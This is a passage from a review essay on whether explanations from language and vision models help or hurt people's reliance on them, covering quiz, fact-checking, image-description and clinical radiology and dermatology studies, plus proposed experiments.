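When participants had links, they opened them only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them, though the people who chose to click may have been more careful anyway. They still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, even though the linked pages were real and mostly accurate.

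Contradictions also seem to have helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were supposed to support. One put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave the populations as 430 million for South America and 213 million for Brazil, which would make Brazil's share about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how many people noticed the contradictions, though 19 participants wrote that contradictions had made them disagree. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the contradictions occurred in only three questions, which people may have found easier.

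If contradictions do help people notice errors, overreliance could get worse as models write better. A newer model might still be wrong about Brazil but leave out the figures that would reveal the mistake.

### A study in which explanations did less harm

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that explanations did not significantly increase overreliance. They asked 208 people to consider eight claims, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and buttons that opened the two documents behind the verdict. One group also received an explanation of each verdict, and another an explanation of the model's certainty. Everyone then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

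| Group | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily lead to overreliance when people have access to the evidence. But their results conflict less with the earlier study than this suggests. The use of wrong verdicts was 4.0 points higher when the verdict was explained, close to the 4.6 points that Kim and colleagues found without links. Each group made about 276 decisions about wrong verdicts, so by a rough calculation the margin of error on the 4.0-point difference is at least eight points. The experiment can't rule out an effect as large as the 8.7 points that Kim and colleagues found with links.

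The studies differ more clearly in how often people followed wrong advice at all, which was 36% of the time in the fact-checking study and 77% with Theta. This is probably partly because people who doubted Theta had to commit to the opposite answer, whereas the fact-checking study let participants ask for more research. Theta's questions were also deliberately hard.

Easier access to evidence may have helped as well. The documents opened in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Only three people never opened any. The explanations also quoted the documents, so readers could check whether the model had misread them. But explanations still replaced some of the checking. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations.

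Every group could open the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that the evidence prevented overreliance. To test that, researchers could present the same claims with the documents in the window, with a link to them, or without them, and give explanations to half the participants in each condition.

### Scores for explanations of pictures people can't see

A blind person who asks a model about a photograph can't check the answer against the picture. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing such users two scores for the quality of the model's explanation.

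Visual fidelity measures how many of the details in the explanation are really in the picture. GPT-4o turns the explanation into $K$ yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a clock on the building?", and answers them by examining the picture. The score is the share of "yes" answers:

$$S_{\text{VF}} = \frac{\text{number of "yes" answers}}{K}$$

Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation supports the model's answer more than it supports the alternatives. The software hides any mention of the possible answers in the explanation and turns each possible answer into a statement. Another model then estimates the probability $P_j$ that the explanation implies statement $j$. With $P_0$ for the answer the model gave,

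$$S_{\text{C}} = \frac{P_0}{\sum_j P_j}$$

In one example, a model answered that a photograph was taken at noon, but the correct answer was afternoon. Its explanation mentioned a clock but not the time on it, and stated that the shadows showed the sun at its highest. The visual fidelity score was 0.50. The explanation implied noon with a probability of 0.98, afternoon with 0.72, and the other options with almost none, so contrastiveness was about 0.98/1.71 = 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, which indicates that the explanation is weak.

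He and colleagues tested the scores on people who saw a question, LLaVA-1.5's answer and its explanation, but not the picture. Participants judged the answer right or wrong, or chose "unsure". For each version of the test, the researchers collected 150 judgments of right answers and 150 of wrong ones. The table converts the reported rates into numbers of judgments, and its accuracy column leaves out "unsure" responses.

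| Shown with the explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 118 | 91 | 27 | 59.1% |
| A random number | 104 | 76 | 28 | 59.9% |
| Visual fidelity | 124 | 88 | 36 | 62.9% |
| Contrastiveness | 127 | 85 | 42 | 64.1% |
| Both scores | 122 | 73 | 49 | 66.4% |
| The two scores multiplied | 122 | 68 | 54 | 70.2% |

Showing the multiplied score raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points. It reduced overreliance from 60.7% to 45.3% and underreliance from 14.0% to 8.7%. Unlike the explanations in Theta's answers, the score clearly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

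However, a random number reduced overreliance to 50.7%, about two thirds of the same improvement. It did so by making people more doubtful of everything, which also raised under-reliance to 18.0%. Measuring only overreliance would have made the random number look like a success.

People seem to have used the scores as a general rating of confidence. When He and colleagues showed the same numbers under different names, including simply "AI confidence", the results hardly changed. The experiment didn't show participants LLaVA's own confidence, so we don't know whether that would have worked as well. On 500 questions about everyday pictures, the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right was 0.046, compared with 0.164 for the multiplied score. The multiplied score did better on harder, exam-style questions, with a gap of 0.144 compared with 0.356 for the model's confidence.

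GPT-4o may also have helped because it was the better model. It answered 91% of the everyday questions correctly, while LLaVA answered 70%, so people might have done even better by asking GPT-4o directly. Smaller models could check the details in the pictures about as reliably as GPT-4o, but He and colleagues didn't test the smaller models' scores on people.

A short list of details that GPT-4o could and couldn't confirm worked better than the visual fidelity score it replaced. Accuracy was 68.6% with the list and 62.9% with the score, while overreliance was 45.3% with the list and 58.7% with the score. On photographs taken by blind people, such lists raised accuracy from 59.4% to 69.1%. He and colleagues haven't yet tested any of this with blind users, who would have far more practice than most people at judging descriptions of things they can't see.

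The scores compare an explanation with the picture and the possible answers, not with what happened inside LLaVA, so the experiment supports Fok and Weld's view that an explanation can help people without being faithful.

### Why people accept bad explanations

Kim and colleagues suggest that people who lack time or knowledge judge an explanation by superficial features such as fluency. The nearly equal ratings for right and wrong answers fit this account. Explanations also seem to satisfy people's curiosity. When Theta gave a wrong answer without links, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if there was no explanation, but only 27.6% did if there was one.

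Asking follow-up questions may not help much either. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people answered questions by talking to ChatGPT, then repeated the tasks with suggestions for questioning it further. They became more confident in 19 of 47 cases but changed their answer in only 3. Nine of the 16 believed ChatGPT's explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers. The study is too small to measure the effect of conversation, but it gives little evidence that conversation helps people judge a model better.

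Effort is another likely cause. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the effort of checking against what is at stake, so they may check an email to their boss but not a model's classification of a tweet's mood. With Theta, participants spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.08 minutes when they ignored the links, and they were paid the same either way. Skipping the links was reasonable for anyone who wanted to finish quickly, so we may learn little from it about how people behave when a mistake would hurt them.

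If effort is the problem, making people think should help more than giving them more to read. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, asking people to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's answer improved reliance, and so did offering a second opinion. Explanations that listed the important features or showed similar examples had no clear effect.

The right explanation may also depend on how much a person already trusts the system. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave people 30 problems, told them the correct answer after each one, and asked them to rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. People with high trust accepted more of the AI's wrong answers, while those with low trust rejected more of its correct ones.

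Srinivasan and Thomason then showed reasons for the AI's answer only when people's trust was below 5. In tests with the public and with doctors, this reduced wrongful rejections at those moments by 13% to 31%. When trust was above 8, they instead showed reasons the AI might be wrong, which reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. Showing either kind of explanation every time worked less well. A forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance when trust was high, so the reasons for doubt may have worked partly by slowing people down.

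This makes sense because a persuasive explanation helps someone who rejects too many right answers and harms someone who already accepts too many wrong ones. But a system that adapts in this way needs an estimate of how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't estimate this accurately from people's behaviour, and few users would want to rate their trust after every question.

### Short tasks, paid participants and older models

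The experiments with Theta, LLaVA and the fact-checking system all showed people the AI's answer before they had given their own, so someone who "accepted" a wrong answer may have believed it already. Raees and Papangelis recommend asking people for their own answer first, to distinguish agreement from influence. Researchers can then count how often people who were wrong switch to the AI's correct answer, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. But committing to an answer first may itself reduce overreliance, and hardly anyone uses a chatbot that way.

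The tasks were also short, typically about 15 minutes with Theta and 30 minutes in the fact-checking study. People who use a system for several months might learn which mistakes it tends to make, or they might stop checking its answers after a long run of correct ones. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or paid online workers, who often had no special knowledge of the task and nothing to lose from a mistake.

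The models are old by December 2026 standards. Theta's explanations came from a 2024 version of ChatGPT, and LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023. More importantly, researchers arranged for Theta, the fact-checking system and LLaVA to be wrong half the time. This makes wrong answers easy to study, but people using a good model would see fewer of them.

As models improve, average accuracy becomes a worse guide to whether explanations work. Suppose an AI answers 98 of 100 questions correctly, and persuasive explanations again raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers from 70% to 90%. Users accept 19.6 more right answers and only 0.4 more wrong ones, so the explanations seem very helpful unless accepting a wrong answer is more than 49 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Yet users are no better at spotting the two wrong answers, which may now be harder to recognise.

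A realistic test would therefore use an AI that is nearly always right and measure what people do when it is wrong. If the model is right 98% of the time, researchers would need 10,000 decisions for each kind of explanation to observe 200 responses to wrong answers. Companies with millions of users could collect that many decisions in a day, but they would have to be willing to record which answers were wrong and publish how often people accepted them.

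## What happens when doctors see AI explanations of medical images

Most people in the reliance experiments were not experts on the questions they answered. Doctors know what a melanoma or a lung nodule looks like, and they usually have the image in front of them, so they ought to be better than most people at telling a good explanation from a bad one. Most of the evidence is about classifiers, but researchers have begun to test generated explanations too.

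### Trust and performance in studies of classifiers

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research up to March 2023 and found only ten studies that measured how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no clear effect in three, and increased or decreased it in the other two, depending on the explanation. These results don't show whether the AI deserved the trust. In one of the ten studies, explanations made 41 medical practitioners more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them spot the wrong ones.

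A later review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), covered 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen tested whether explanations changed how well clinicians performed when using AI. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and made performance worse in two. Three studies found that explanations led clinicians to accept more of the AI's wrong advice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics.

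Under Rudin's second principle, a fall in trust can be a good result. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) asked 20 Dutch radiologists to assess lung nodules on CT scans with an AI's help. All saw the AI's findings, and half also saw descriptions of each nodule's size, solidity, edges and location. Trust fell significantly in that half, perhaps because the features described did not consistently support the AI's estimates of malignancy. But two radiologists had written the descriptions, so a mismatch gave no evidence of how the AI had reached its estimate. The two groups changed their assessments about equally often after seeing the AI's advice.

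### Annotated X-rays with advice that was always right

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays with little formal training. Each doctor reviewed eight chest X-rays with written findings and a suggested diagnosis, and for half of them arrows pointed to the area behind the diagnosis. On the six cases the researchers could analyse, the arrows raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.66%. The radiologists' gain of 3.41% was not statistically significant.

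All the advice was correct, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the advice. A doctor who accepted every diagnosis without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. The experiment did not test whether doctors would reject wrong advice, which appropriate reliance also requires. Gaube and colleagues chose this design to test an ideal case, and they note that participants in their earlier experiment with the same materials often failed to reject wrong advice. A radiologist drew the arrows, so the result is stronger evidence that accurate pointers help in general than that any attribution method does.

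Experience only partly protects doctors against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

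### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier much like a concept bottleneck. It detects features that dermatologists use, such as black dots near the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two features of melanoma. It names the features and outlines them on the image. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary classifier. This supports Rudin's view that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, at least for a prediction task with an established vocabulary.

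To test whether the explanations helped, the researchers had 116 clinicians diagnose the same lesions in successive rounds, at least two weeks apart. Nearly all began without AI. They then saw the AI's diagnosis and, in the last round, its explanation too. Average balanced accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation added. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. But adding the explanation raised clinicians' trust in the AI by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%.

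Agreement with the AI's wrong diagnoses rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so the explanations may have done no harm or a lot of harm. The study does show that trust can rise without a measurable improvement in diagnosis.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers had a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) found that explanations significantly raised 76 dermatologists' balanced accuracy, from 79.9% to 82.7%. They suggest that the result improved because the new classifier was more accurate, the software showed only its most confident explanation, and participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence for every lesion.

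In both melanoma studies, participants saw the explanations last, on lesions they had already diagnosed with AI help but no explanations, so some of the 2.8-point gain could come from practice. The follow-up also tracked where the dermatologists looked. Their eyes paused at more points when they disagreed with the AI, with or without an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the number of pauses did not differ significantly between the rounds with and without explanations, so there is no sign that explanations made the dermatologists look harder at its mistakes.

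### Radiologists with advice from GPT-4

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of generated explanations. In this experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short patient description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

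The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI. The others saw advice in one of three formats, all from a version of GPT-4 that was already old when the experiment ran in late 2025:

- 24 radiologists saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- 30 saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification.
- 23 saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

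The last two columns of the table show ranges because Spitzer and colleagues reported cases with correct explanations separately from cases with incorrect ones. For the list, "followed" means the radiologist gave the diagnosis at the top.

| Advice | GPT-4's diagnoses that were right | Gain over no AI (points) | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
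| Ranked list | 65% (first item), 80% (any item) | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group without AI. It also beat the bare-diagnosis group by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the list group by 9.7 points.

The ranked list's result was surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases. The right diagnosis was second on the list in three of these and missing from it in the other four. Radiologists still gave GPT-4's wrong first choice as their answer at least 63% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities.

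They conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors "identify and correct potential errors". The experiment gives some support for choosing reasoning over a ranked list, but it is much less clear whether reasoning is better than no explanation.

### A better explanation or a better answer

GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Doctors who saw the step-by-step reasoning therefore also saw slightly more accurate diagnoses, whether or not the reasoning itself helped them.

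A rough calculation shows how much this might matter. Radiologists followed right advice about 90% of the time. They rejected about 70% of the wrong advice, but the diagnosis they gave instead may also have been wrong, so their accuracy on those cases was somewhere between 0% and 70%. One case is worth five points out of 100. If GPT-4 gets one more case right, the radiologists' accuracy should rise by an amount between

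$$5 \times (0.9 - 0.7) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad 5 \times (0.9 - 0) = 4.5$$

points. The better answers could thus account for as little as a seventh of the 7.2-point advantage or for well over half of it.

Spitzer and colleagues anticipated this problem and made two checks. In the first, they used a regression to adjust for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. The step-by-step group's odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times those of the bare-diagnosis group. This is their best evidence that the format itself matters. But the adjustment sorts advice only into right and wrong. It ignores how plausible a wrong diagnosis was, which could differ between formats because they were not always wrong about the same patients.

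The second check kept only the cases in which all the formats were equally right or equally wrong. In these cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with a bare diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this check excludes the cases in which the advice made the most difference.

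That reply is fair because the percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, too few to rule out a useful effect. The scores are also so high that GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all eight. We can therefore learn almost nothing from this check about whether reasoning helps doctors reject wrong advice.

The step-by-step group also did better under other adjustments, but its advantage was smaller or less certain. After the researchers adjusted for decision time and for the length of the advice and the answers, its lead over the bare-diagnosis group shrank to 2.5 points. This adjustment may be too strict, since a good explanation might work by making doctors spend longer on a case. When the researchers instead adjusted for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, they described the lead as significant only at the looser 10% level. The paper prints the same estimate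 for two different comparisons here, so the size of that lead is uncertain.

Each group had 23 to 30 people, so a few unusually good radiologists could also have affected the results. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out.

### Whether the radiologists used the reasoning

The step-by-step group followed 30.4% of the wrong advice it received. The bare-diagnosis group followed 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the accompanying text was right, so seeing the reasoning did not clearly help doctors catch errors. The reasoning looks helpful only when compared with the ranked list. However, the step-by-step group made just 92 decisions about wrong advice (four cases for each of 23 people), so the margin of error on the comparison is at least 12 percentage points, and the study could have missed a real improvement.

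Whether the explanation was correct also made little difference. When GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was right and 94.0% if the reasoning was wrong. This suggests that they didn't judge the diagnosis by checking the reasoning, though they were right to accept a correct diagnosis even when the reasoning was wrong.

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were right, the step-by-step and bare-diagnosis groups followed the advice almost equally often (90.8% and 90.1%). When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong, the step-by-step group followed the advice more often (94.0% against 81.2%). This suggests that a long, orderly argument makes doctors readier to accept a diagnosis whether or not the argument is sound, though the figures come from partly different cases and don't prove that faulty reasoning persuaded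 anyone. With a model that is right 80% of the time, that readiness raises accuracy. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so copying its answers would have improved their results.

Some older models often made a wrong diagnosis sound reasonable. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) gave seven vision-language models 180 medical images with a brief description of each patient. The models made the right diagnosis in 24.0% of their answers and reported findings that weren't in the image in 67.4%. Yet two radiologists judged that the reported findings suited the stated diagnosis in 70.2% of the answers. So at least 37.6% of the answers combined a plausible argument with an invented finding. Newer models invent fewer findings, but doctors still have to check the findings against the image because they can't detect an invented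 one from the argument alone.

### When a model drafts the report

Vision-language models now draft whole reports for radiologists to edit, and several recent studies have tested whether the drafts are good enough. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists rated each report using a fixed scoring guide and found faulty sentences in 12.3% of the AI's reports and 11.0% of radiologists' reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a review, describes a larger comparison in which raters accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. The drafts come close to human quality, but neither result shows how often a busy radiologist would correct the faulty ones.

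In one study described in the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, AI drafts cut the reading time for a chest X-ray from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Radiologists also caught more of some abnormalities. For example, detection of widening of the mediastinum, the central part of the chest, rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. The study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer. The results are encouraging, but an average can improve even if radiologists miss more of the abnormalities that the draft leaves out.

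In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists wrote reports on 50 X-rays with and without suggested text, and those who accepted more suggestions saved more time. A hospital that judged the software by the time it saved would reward radiologists for accepting suggestions, much as the X-ray experiment did when all its advice was right.

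Few of these studies test explanations separately from the AI's diagnosis. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, six radiologists made diagnoses from written descriptions of scans, first unaided and then, six weeks later, after seeing both the diagnosis and the reasoning of the language model DeepSeek-R1. Any improvement could have come from the diagnosis, the reasoning or the second attempt.

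In interviews reported in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists put the most trust in the type of explanation that resembled clinical reasoning. But another type helped them find local errors by letting them verify individual lesions. If this holds up in larger studies, a developer who asks doctors which explanation they prefer may choose the less useful one.

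### A trial that holds the answer fixed

Researchers should show doctors the same diagnosis with and without the explanation, to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of a better answer. They could collect right and wrong diagnoses from a late-2026 vision-language model and show each in four versions.

| Shown with the diagnosis | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How often doctors follow the diagnosis alone |
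| The model's reasoning | Whether the explanation changes this |
| Equally long background on the disease | Whether any fluent text has the same effect |
| The reasoning with one invented finding added | Whether doctors check the reasoning against the image |

Each doctor would see all four versions, but on different patients, and each patient would appear in all four versions across the doctors. Differences in the doctors' skill and the difficulty of the cases would then largely cancel out. No doctor would diagnose the same patient twice, which would remove the practice effect that complicates the melanoma studies. The main result would be how often doctors followed the AI's diagnosis, reported separately for right and wrong diagnoses.

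Suppose the reasoning reduced the share of wrong diagnoses that doctors followed from 30% to 20%. Researchers would need about 290 decisions on wrong diagnoses in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this, and more if each doctor tends to be consistent in following or rejecting them. Two hundred radiologists with 20 cases each, six of them with a wrong diagnosis, would make 300 such decisions per version. Two hundred is about twice as many radiologists as Spitzer and colleagues recruited.

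Six errors in 20 is far more than doctors should expect from a good current model, so they might become suspicious. Researchers could start with a run of correct advice, as Dratsch and colleagues did, or spread the errors over several weeks of work. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) used part of this approach in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented breast-imaging cases with risk estimates that either fitted the case or conflicted with it, though the trainees read reports instead of images.

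Researchers could add a false finding to some drafted reports and delete a true one from others, then count how many radiologists correct the error. Half of the drafts would come with a box marking each finding on the image. The boxes should help radiologists catch false findings, because they can look inside a box and see nothing abnormal. But the boxes might make deleted findings harder to catch, by drawing attention to other parts of the image.
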